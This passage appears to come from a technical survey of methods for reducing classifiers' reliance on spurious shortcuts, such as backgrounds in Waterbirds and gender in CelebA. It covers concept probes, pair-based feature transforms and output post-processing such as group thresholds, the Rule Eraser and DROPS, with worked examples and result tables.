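Vitry and colleagues also start from mistakes, but use them to find directions in a frozen network's features. Their method needs a held-out set with ordinary class labels.

1. Cut patches from the images that the network assigns to one class, and compute their features.
2. Approximate each feature vector as a sum of ten *concept* vectors with non-negative weights. Since nothing can be subtracted, concepts tend to correspond to recognisable things such as feathers or waves.
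3. For every misclassified image, calculate how the loss changes with the features a, and take one large step that makes the right answer more likely, a′ = a − d∇L. The network's weights stay the same.
4. Express a and a′ in terms of the concepts and note which ones switched on or off.

When the network mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, the bird is in the image, so the missing evidence is more likely to be water than bird. The last step should therefore switch the water concept on. When the network mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the step should switch water off. A concept's score averages how much more often it switches on than off in the first kind of error and how much more often it switches off than on in the second. If the share of missed waterbirds with water active rose from 10% to 80%, and the share of false waterbirds with water active fell from 90% to 20%, both differences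 would be 0.7, and so would the score.

Vitry and colleagues treat concepts that score above 0.55 as spurious. For each new image, they subtract those concepts from the features, rescale the result to the features' original length, and pass it to the old final layer. As a control, they suppress the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

| Worst-group accuracy | No correction | Concepts found by the probe | Random concepts |
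|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% ± 1.5 | 63.8% ± 4.0 | 43.7% ± 8.5 |
| CelebA | 43.4% ± 2.5 | 53.8% ± 4.1 | 45.4% ± 17.9 |

On Waterbirds, overall accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%. This average is over the test images, half of which have an unusual background, rather than the training mix. The Waterbirds concepts are easy to recognise. A separate image-labelling model described the patches behind them with words such as "bamboo" and "wave".

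The CelebA result is harder to interpret. The random control varies so much between runs that it doesn't rule out a similar gain from removing arbitrary concepts. The concepts found by the probe correlate only weakly with gender and show hair texture, lips and eye make-up. Cues to gender are spread over the whole face, so a method built on small patches cannot easily capture them in one direction. Suppressing hair texture might also remove evidence about hair colour. Vitry and colleagues didn't test a useful comparison, a threshold that equalises accuracy on blond and dark hair, which also needs no attribute labels.

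The method can also lower worst-group accuracy. On a set of coloured digits in which colour usually matched the digit, it fell from 31.2% to 23.0%, and to 15.0% when the held-out set had no correlation between colour and digit, probably because colour and shape shared concepts. Suppression also lowered worst-group accuracy in a network with no colour bias, from 88.3% to 82.4% or less.

Vitry and colleagues also used some attribute information to choose their settings, since they picked the threshold of 0.55 after comparing scores with the known backgrounds and colours. They reused the Waterbirds settings on CelebA without adjustment, so CelebA is the fairer test.

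### Two shortcuts at once

Almost all the evidence for text-based methods comes from data with one shortcut. Mertia and colleagues tested these methods with frozen CLIP features on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, the background and an object. The worst-group figures below are for images in which both are misleading. "Told" means that the researchers replaced the language model's guesses with expert-written descriptions of the two true shortcuts.

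| Method | Overall, trained final layer | Worst group, trained final layer | Worst group, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.18% | 38.71% | 0.00% |
| RoboShot | 72.40% | 8.06% | 0.00% |
| PRISM-mini | 73.79% | 11.29% | 6.45% |
| PRISM-mini, told | 76.61% | 20.97% | 9.68% |
| PRISM | 61.49% | 3.23% | 1.61% |
| PRISM, told | 67.94% | 17.74% | 30.65% |
| FairerCLIP | 50.81% | 8.06% | 58.06% |
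| SEM | unchanged | unchanged | 61.29% |

With a trained final layer, every method that changes the image features does worse than no correction, both in the worst group and overall. PRISM's classifier behaves almost as if its only input were the shortcuts. When used with prompts, however, FairerCLIP and SEM beat the uncorrected trained classifier in the worst group.

The worst-group figures are multiples of 1/62, which suggests 62 test images per group and 496 in all. The interval around 38.71% would then be about 12 points either way, too narrow to explain PRISM's drop. The plain classifier's overall accuracy is less certain. The supplement to the same paper gives it as 83.87%, which is exactly 416 of 496 images, but no single run on 496 images could give 81.18%.

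Part of the problem is that the language model lists the wrong spurious attributes. The background can be inferred from the class names because cars and scenery go together in the real world, but nothing in "urban car" and "country car" suggests that someone pasted a fire hydrant or a cow beside each vehicle. Yet specifying both shortcuts in PRISM only raises worst-group accuracy from 3.23% to 17.74%, still less than half of what the uncorrected features give.

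Mertia and colleagues suggest that the overlap between the two shortcuts is a likely reason. After the class information they share is removed, the text directions for background and object have a cosine similarity of 0.58. If a and b are unit vectors in the background and object directions, removing a turns b into b − 0.58a, which has length √(1 − 0.58²) = 0.81. Most of the object cue remains, and a final layer trained on skewed data will use it.

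Adding an object to the earlier two-feature example shows what happens when a correction removes one of two shortcuts. The features are now the car, the background and the object, each with independent noise of variance 1. The background and the object are shortcuts, and each matches the car type 95% of the time. Linear regression gives each shortcut 0.756 times the weight of the car. If the background is removed and the regression is refit, the object still has 0.756 times the weight of the car.

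| | Nothing removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts match | 95.7% | 91.9% | 84.1% |
| Only the background misleads | 75.3% | 91.9% | 84.1% |
| Only the object misleads | 75.3% | 57.7% | 84.1% |
| Both mislead | 36.3% | 57.7% | 84.1% |

Accuracy on images with a misleading object falls by 18 points because the background no longer outweighs the object. Someone who measured only the effect of unusual backgrounds would conclude that the erasure had clearly worked.

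But leftover reliance on the object can't be the whole explanation. In the same example, cleanly removing one shortcut raises accuracy from 36.3% to 57.7% where both shortcuts mislead, whereas PRISM lowered it. The angle between the directions also shouldn't matter to a projection that removes both at once, since neither survives, but it does matter if a method removes them one after the other. Removing a and then b turns the object direction into 0.58(0.58b − a), which has length 0.47, because the second step puts some of a back.

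Mertia and colleagues' second suggestion, that removing several text directions also removes information about the car, fits the results better. Overall accuracy falls even when PRISM is given both shortcuts, and the test set has equal numbers of images in every group, so this isn't the usual drop from giving up a helpful cue. Losing information about the label would also explain why the text-based methods did worse than the uncorrected classifier on Waterbirds, which has only one shortcut.

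### Separating similar images from different classes

Mertia and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no description of the shortcut. In CLIP's features, two UrbanCars images with the same type of car and the same background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing the background lowers it to 0.589, and changing the type of car, which is the class, lowers it to 0.584, so the background affects similarity almost as much as the class does. When the network gives images of different classes very similar features, a good guess is therefore that the images share a shortcut.

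The training set contains 4,000 cars of each type, which makes 16 million pairs with one of each. A city car and a country car share a background only if exactly one of them is in an unusual place, which happens with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%. The probability that they share an object is the same. So only 18.1% of all such pairs share at least one shortcut, and 0.9% share both. Among the 986 pairs whose similarity exceeds the method's threshold, 94.8% share at least one and 47.6% share both. The researchers used attribute labels to count these pairs but not to select them.

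The method has four steps.

1. Collect the set P of all pairs from different classes with similarity above a threshold τ₁.
2. Collect a set Q of pairs from the same class with similarity below another threshold τ₂, and keep about as many as there are in P.
3. Train a square matrix W, starting from the identity, to push the pairs in P apart and pull the pairs in Q together.
4. Keep W fixed and train a final layer on the transformed features, scaled to length 1.

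If s is the cosine similarity of a pair after applying W, the loss is

average over P of max(0, s − m₁) + average over Q of max(0, m₂ − s).

The margins m₁ and m₂ determine how far each pair's similarity has to move. With m₁ = 0.3, a pair in P with similarity 0.8 adds 0.5 to the sum for P, while a pair whose similarity has dropped to 0.2 adds nothing and no longer affects W. Mertia and colleagues set m₁ below τ₁ and m₂ above τ₂, so every selected pair adds to its sum at the start. The network stays fixed, and W has about 590,000 entries, compared with some 300 million weights in CLIP's image encoder.

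With a trained final layer, W raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 38.71% to 81.18%. Even with only 62 images per group, a 42-point improvement is far too large to be due to chance. Overall accuracy on the balanced test set was 90.59%, no lower than without W. Classification by prompts also gave 81.18% in the worst group, 20 points above SEM. Mertia and colleagues don't report accuracy over the training mix, where giving up two reliable shortcuts might lower accuracy.

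The loss pulls distant members of a class together and pushes apart pairs that share a shortcut, and both parts are necessary. In single runs, the full method reached 83.87% worst-group accuracy, compared with 79.03% without the margins, 61.29% with pulling alone and 58.06% with pushing alone. Pulling therefore helps about as much as pushing. Some of the gain seems to come from better class separation in general rather than from finding the shortcuts.

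Unlike an eraser, W keeps all the original information in the features unless training makes it singular, because it can otherwise be inverted. A linear layer could compute the same scores from x as from Wx by using different weights, and scaling the vectors to length 1 changes this only slightly. The improvement with a trained layer must therefore depend on how that layer is fitted. W stretches directions that separate the classes and shrinks others, so a fit that favours small weights will tend towards a rule based on the car. The shortcuts can still be read from the transformed features, so training a different kind of final layer on those features might bring the shortcuts back.

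Better features can help as much as the correction. DINOv3, an image network trained without text, reached 80.65% in the worst group with an ordinary final layer and no debiasing, almost the same as CLIP with W. Adding W raised this to 83.87%, a difference of two images out of 62. Text-based methods can't be used on DINOv3 because it has no text vectors. Anyone free to choose the network may find it simpler to try another one than to debias the first.

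### Does it work without any group labels?

The method depends on *conflicting* images, in which a shortcut goes against the usual correlation. If every city car were pictured in a city and every country car in the country, no pair from different classes would share a background, and the most similar pairs would be close for some other reason. The most useful images are those in which neither shortcut matches the car. UrbanCars has only 20 of these among its 8,000 training images, but they appear in half of all the pairs that share both shortcuts.

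BFFHQ shows how performance changes as conflicting images become more common.

| Conflicting images in training | No correction | PRISM | Pair method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78.0% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| 1% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| 2% | 87.6% | 89.6% | 90.7% |
| 5% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.9% |

The method helps most, by 6 points, where conflicting images are rarest. Mertia and colleagues present the 12-point rise in the last column as an advantage of taking pairs from the data, but the uncorrected classifier improves by 14 points over the same range. With prompts instead of a trained layer, SEM was slightly ahead at 0.5% (88.4% against 88.0%), as might be expected of a method that needs no conflicting images.

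The theory also assumes that the attribute value most common in one class is uncommon in the others. CelebA breaks this assumption because women are the majority among both blond and dark-haired people. A blond woman and a dark-haired woman share the attribute value, but neither is a rare case, so separating them provides little information about blond men. Mertia and colleagues report no results on CelebA.

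On BAR, a data set of human actions in typical places, the pair method beat PRISM by 1.41 points with a trained final layer. That is 1/71, which suggests a difference of one test image. With prompts and 1% conflicting images in training, it led PRISM by 11.73 points. With a trained final layer, the pair method's advantage over text-based methods is convincing on UrbanCars and Waterbirds but small on BAR and BFFHQ.

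On Waterbirds, the pair method raised worst-group accuracy from 73.67% to 80.01% with a trained final layer, and reached 81.95% with prompts. Methods that use group labels do much better. DFR, which refits the final layer on a balanced sample, reached 92.9%, and Group DRO reached 91.4%. The comparison is rough because the DFR and Group DRO networks were trained on Waterbirds, while CLIP was not. Refitting a final layer on a balanced sample of the same CLIP features would show how much of the gap comes from the missing labels, but none of the experiments here did this.

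Finally, someone has to choose the two thresholds and two margins. Mertia and colleagues chose them separately for each data set using held-out validation images, and accuracy stayed within a few points over a broad range of thresholds. They don't say which measure they used to choose. If it was worst-group accuracy, the validation images needed attribute labels, even though the training images did not. One could instead use overall accuracy, which is informative on a balanced validation set but barely reflects performance on rare groups in a skewed one.

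A team with group labels for validation can use them to refit the final layer directly. DFR does this on Waterbirds with a balanced sample of only about 500 images. The pair method is more useful when a team cannot collect that many labels or does not know what they should record, but the team then has no measure of the method's worst-group accuracy.

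## Correcting a model when only its outputs are visible

A customer who buys a classifier as a service sends in an image or a form and receives a probability for each class. The weights and features stay with the seller, so the customer cannot insert an eraser or refit the final layer. But the customer can still use examples with known label y and attribute z to change the rule that turns the probabilities into predictions.

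### A separate threshold for each attribute value

The oldest remedy, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), aims for equalized odds. A lender satisfies equalized odds if people who would repay get loans at the same rate in every racial group (the true positive rate), and people who would default also get loans at the same rate in every group (the false positive rate). A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, even when it violates demographic parity.

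Fitting the thresholds takes three steps.

1. For each attribute value, vary the threshold on the score and plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate. This gives one ROC curve per group.
2. Find the points that every group can reach. A group can reach any point on its own curve, and any point on a straight line between two of them by choosing at random between two thresholds.
3. Pick the shared point with the lowest expected cost of errors, and give each group the threshold or pair of thresholds that produces it.

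Suppose a strict threshold gives men a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 60%, while a lenient one gives 30% and 80%. Choosing between them by a fair coin flip for each man gives 20% and 70%. If a single threshold gives women the same rates, the two groups have equalized odds.

Fitting a separate threshold for each group requires only scores, labels and attributes. Every later prediction also requires the person's attribute, because a score of 0.6 may be above one group's threshold and below another's. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) studies what happens when the attribute information is unreliable.

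In the two-feature bird example, the uncorrected score was x₁ + 0.756x₂. Setting the threshold to +0.756 over water and −0.756 over land cancels the background's average contribution. This raises worst-group accuracy from 57.7% to Φ(1/1.254) = 78.7%, and every group has that same accuracy. Label-conditional erasure reached 84.1% because it also removed the noise in the background feature, which a threshold cannot do.

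Hardt and colleagues tested several criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the attribute. They assumed that a lender profits from a loan only if the chance of repayment is above 82%. A single threshold earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. *Equal opportunity*, which equalises only the true positive rate and needs no coin flips, earned 92.8%. Equalized odds reduces profit because the shared point has to lie on or below every group's curve, so the lender classifies everyone as poorly as the group for which the score is least informative.

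The coin flips are also hard to defend to the people affected, since two applicants with the same score and attribute can get different decisions. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) examines this conflict between group thresholds and treating similar people alike. Cruz and Hardt partly address the problem with a linear program that finds the best thresholds when error rates may differ between groups by a chosen amount. In their example, allowing a difference of five percentage points makes the coin flips unnecessary.

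Outputs also cannot show why groups differ. Hardt and colleagues construct one case where the best score uses the attribute itself and another where it uses something like income, which is related to the attribute but determines repayment. The joint distribution of label, attribute and score is identical in both cases, so no test based on only these three can tell them apart.

### Dividing out the attribute

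The Inference-Time Rule Eraser, from Zhang and colleagues, corrects a model's outputs without changing its features. It doesn't need the spurious attribute at prediction time.

Suppose the features x reveal the attribute z, so that conditioning on z adds nothing to them. Bayes' rule then gives the model's output as

p(y | x) = p(x | y, z) · p(y | z) / p(x | z).

The factor p(y | z) is how often each label accompanies the attribute in the training data. In a fair population, marked here with a star, the attribute would say nothing about the label, and each of the k classes would have probability 1/k:

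p\*(y | x) = p(x | y, z) · (1/k) / p\*(x | z).

If p(x | y, z) is the same in both populations, dividing the second equation by the first gives

p\*(y | x) = p(y | x) / p(y | z) × a factor that is the same for every class.

The correction therefore divides each class probability by the probability of that class given the attribute, then rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.60, and 80% of training examples with this attribute belong to class 1. Dividing each class's probability by its share of those examples gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 for class 1 and 0.40/0.20 = 2.0 for class 2. The corrected probability of class 1 is 0.75/(0.75 + 2.0) = 0.27, so the prediction changes to class 2. The model's original probability for class 1 was lower than the attribute alone would justify, so the rest of the evidence favored class 2.

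With two classes, this amounts to moving the decision threshold from 50% to p(y = 1 | z). For the Waterbirds training mix, the classifier would predict "waterbird" when its original probability for that class is above 85% over water or above about 1.6% over land. For CelebA, the thresholds for "blond" would be about 24% for women and 2% for men. Both are below 50% because blond hair is rare, so some of the correction is unrelated to gender. Multiplying the quotients by each label's overall frequency before rescaling would keep the original share of blond people and remove only the link between blond hair and gender.

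### How the patch model works

Zhang and colleagues train a small second network, the *patch model*, to predict from the image alone the output the deployed model would give if it used only the attribute z. They train it on labelled examples, which they call the calibration set. Counting labelled examples would also give an estimate of p(y | z), but applying that estimate would require knowing z for every new image.

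The method computes its training targets from the deployed model's outputs. For each calibration image, it averages the log class probabilities with the typical log probabilities for each other label, taken from images with that label and the same attribute. Evidence for the different labels should cancel in this average, leaving the attribute's contribution. Because the final layer is linear, averaging its scores is equivalent to averaging the hidden features.

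Suppose a two-class model's outputs, expressed as log-odds in favour of "waterbird", average 5.5 for waterbirds over water and 0.5 for landbirds over water. The model then mistakes a typical landbird over water for a waterbird. The target for a typical image of either bird over water is (5.5 + 0.5)/2 = 3, or a probability of 95%. Subtracting 3 leaves +2.5 for the waterbird and −2.5 for the landbird, which makes both answers correct.

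The user runs a new image through both networks and subtracts the patch model's log probabilities from the deployed model's. An ideal patch model can do better than group thresholds. In the two-feature example, the true log-odds are 2x₁ plus a term that depends only on x₂. Subtracting that term leaves 2x₁, which gives 84.1% accuracy in every group, the same as label-conditional erasure.

### Results on faces, digits and records

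For the image data, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on five sixths of each training set and used the rest to train the patch model, a smaller ResNet-18. UTKFace contains about 20,000 face photographs. Zhang and colleagues made ImageNet-B by adding effects such as snow or fog to photographs, so that each of ten broad classes had its own effect in 95% of cases. The last two rows use tabular data. The group mean is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies.

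| Data set and label | Attribute | Group mean before | Group mean after | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, big nose | Gender | 69.5% | 75.1% | 36.5% | 71.5% |
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 82.4% | 91.5% | 46.1% | 85.6% |
| CelebA, attractive | Gender | 76.9% | 78.8% | 66.2% | 75.7% |
| UTKFace, gender | Ethnicity | 86.6% | 90.1% | 72.6% | 85.0% |
| Handwritten digits | Background colour | 77.9% | 95.9% | 12.9% | 76.4% |
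| ImageNet-B, broad class | Added effect | 61.2% | 75.3% | 26.0% | 49.6% |
| LSAC, law school admission | Race | 64.4% | 69.0% | 19.0% | 57.0% |
| COMPAS, reoffending | Race | 62.4% | 63.6% | 45.5% | 58.4% |

Worst-group accuracy rises on every task, often by a lot. For hair colour, rescaling one class score brought Seo and Han's network to 82.1%, so the patch model may add only a few points on that task. Starting from a fairer network did not improve the final hair colour result. A network trained with an adversarial penalty against gender information went from 61.7% to 85.3% worst-group accuracy. Another, trained to produce similar features for men and women, went from about 55% to only 80.3%.

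The researchers also compared their method with others that need more access, including equalized odds and DFR, which refits the final layer on balanced data. The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between men and women with the same label, averaged over the two labels.

| Method | Blond hair, group mean | Blond hair, worst group | Blond hair, gap | Big nose, group mean | Big nose, worst group | Big nose, gap |
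|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82.4% | 46.1% | 22.1 | 69.5% | 36.5% | 23.3 |
| Equalized odds | 71.9% | 45.1% | 0.7 | 65.0% | 42.2% | 1.5 |
| DFR | 89.5% | 78.4% | 12.3 | 70.2% | 47.6% | 20.8 |
| Rule Eraser | 91.5% | 85.6% | 6.2 | 75.1% | 71.5% | 3.7 |

Equalized odds post-processing nearly closes the gap between men and women in hair-colour classification, but it does not improve results for the worst group. The version tested randomly changes the network's final predictions instead of adjusting the score thresholds. If the network recognises only 46% of blond men, random changes can raise that share only by also labelling more dark-haired men as blond. Much of the equality therefore comes from making predictions for women worse. Adjusting the thresholds would probably have worked better.

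The comparison with DFR is weak evidence that a model's outputs are enough to correct it, because Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% with DFR on hair colour. That is about ten points higher than DFR's score in this table and slightly higher than the Rule Eraser's.

### The loss that the group mean hides

As with Group DRO on CelebA, the group mean can rise while average accuracy over the training mix falls. Zhang and colleagues report the group mean but not this average, although their figures allow a rough estimate for hair colour. If blond men are the worst group both before and after the correction, the group mean, worst-group accuracy and gap confine the other three groups' accuracies to narrow ranges. Weighting the groups by CelebA's training mix gives an average of about 95–96% before the correction and 92–95% after. A loss of a few points may well be worth a gain of almost 40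 for blond men, but the customer should know about the loss.

### Testing the assumptions

The derivation assumes that examples with a given label and attribute look the same in training and in use. The correction adjusts only for how often labels and attributes occur together, so it can't help if, for example, blond men look different in a new population. One experiment tested a milder mismatch by training the patch model on LFW, another collection of faces, and correcting predictions on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 84.4% for blond hair, 70.4% for big noses and 74.7% for attractiveness, each about a point lower than with a CelebA calibration set. This is encouraging, but the deployed model was still tested on the kind of images it had trained on.

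The formula also assumes that the outputs are calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose the true probability of class 1 is 0.70, but an overconfident model doubles the log-odds and outputs 0.84. With p(y = 1 | z) = 0.80 from counting, the corrected probability should be 0.37 but comes out at 0.58, so the prediction stays at class 1 when it should flip to class 0. The patch model is less affected because its targets come from the same outputs, so doubling every log-odds value also doubles the targets and leaves the final answer unchanged. Overconfidence that varies between groups would still cause errors.

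The calibration set has to cover the rare groups. Zhang and colleagues found that about 160 images were enough to cut the gap by more than half. However, 160 images drawn in the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set would include only about two waterbirds on land. Those two images would help set the target for every landbird on land, the largest group.

A skewed calibration set causes another problem, because the patch model takes the whole image as input and can learn about the bird as well as the background. Consider an image over water with log-odds of 3 in the earlier example. The background accounts for all of this, so the bird is ambiguous. The target is (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75 if the image shows a waterbird and (3 + 5.5)/2 = 4.25 if it shows a landbird. Since 95% of such calibration images show waterbirds, a patch model that fits its targets perfectly would predict about 1.9.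 Subtracting this leaves 1.1, or a 75% probability of "waterbird", when it should be 50%. Weighting every group equally when training the patch model raises its prediction to 3, which solves the problem. The large improvements above suggest that the small patch models did not fit their targets this closely.

### Choosing a point between average and worst case

DROPS, the method in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023), lets the user set how much average accuracy to give up, which the Rule Eraser does not. The user chooses a target mix of classes or groups and a distance δ, and DROPS aims for the best accuracy under the least favourable mix within that distance of the target. At δ = 0 it aims for the best average accuracy on the target mix, and at large δ it aims for the best worst-case accuracy.

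Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on one class and 60% accurate on another, and the target mix is half and half. Its average accuracy is 75%. If the mix can differ from the target by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of up to δ = 0.1, the worst case is 28% from the stronger class and 72% from the weaker, which lowers accuracy to 68.4%. Once δ exceeds about 0.69, the mix can consist entirely of the weaker class, and worst-case accuracy is 60%.

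DROPS multiplies the model's probability for class i by gᵢ/πᵢ and chooses the class with the highest result, where πᵢ is the frequency of class i in the data and gᵢ is its weight in the least favourable mix of classes. Fitting uses a labelled validation set and alternates between raising the weights of classes with high loss and rescaling the predictions. Wei and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error with two main terms. One shrinks as the validation set grows. The other depends on how far the model's outputs are from the true probabilities, so more validation data cannot reduce it.

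The method is most useful with many classes. DROPS was tested on a version of CIFAR-10, ten classes of small photographs, in which the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest. It raised the mean class accuracy from 69.3% to 80.2% and the lowest class accuracy from 36.0% to 71.6%. A fixed correction based only on class frequencies reached 77.9% and 63.2%.

On the two-class bird and face data, the method reduces to a single factor, as in class-specific scaling. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Wei and colleagues report both kinds of average.

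| | Average over the training mix | Group mean | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, no correction | 98.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds, DROPS | 98.0% | 88.6% | 77.1% |
| CelebA, no correction | 95.3% | 81.2% | 44.9% |
| CelebA, DROPS | 90.7% | 89.1% | 79.4% |

On CelebA, the group mean rises by almost eight points while the average over the training mix falls by nearly five.

### Later methods and the comparison with erasers

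Some models, such as a credit model, may take the attribute as an explicit input. For these, *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) queries the model twice, once with each value of the attribute, and averages the two outputs. The correction needs neither the person's true attribute nor any labelled data. On three tabular data sets, it reduced the difference in "yes" rates between groups by up to 38%, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. The method removes only the direct effect of the attribute, so a model can still use a postcode as a proxy for race. It also has no equivalent for photographs, where gender is not a separate input.

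Customers who use commercial language models as classifiers lack access to the models' weights and features. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) prompt the model for the probability of each label, and for the probability of each attribute value given each label. They recalibrate these probabilities on labelled examples, then train a small classifier on them under a fairness constraint such as equalized odds. The attribute needn't be known for new inputs because the language model estimates it. A service may return only some of the probabilities. OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o gave only those of the 20 most likely tokens, too few for the 28 occupations in *Bias in Bios*, so the researchers assigned a very low score to any missing occupation.

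Neither this work nor the Rule Eraser experiments include LEACE or label-conditional erasure. On UrbanCars, Zhang and colleagues trained one patch model for the background and one for the object, and subtracted both, which raised worst-group accuracy from 28.1% to 77.8%. Subtracting both is justified there because the two shortcuts are independent given the type of car and the two types are equally common. If the shortcuts tended to occur together for reasons other than the type of car, the correction would count their shared part twice. The closest comparison for the Rule Eraser is with the text-based methods that Mertia and colleagues tested on the same data set, which did worse than no correction when used with a trained final layer. This comparison is indirect because those methods had no attribute labels and worked on frozen CLIP features, whereas Zhang and colleagues had labels for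 both shortcuts and a network trained on the task.

Xian and colleagues applied the same fairness algorithms to the outputs and to the final features of open language models. Using the outputs gave better results when there was little labelled data. A few output probabilities require fitting far fewer weights than a feature vector does, so fewer labelled examples are needed.
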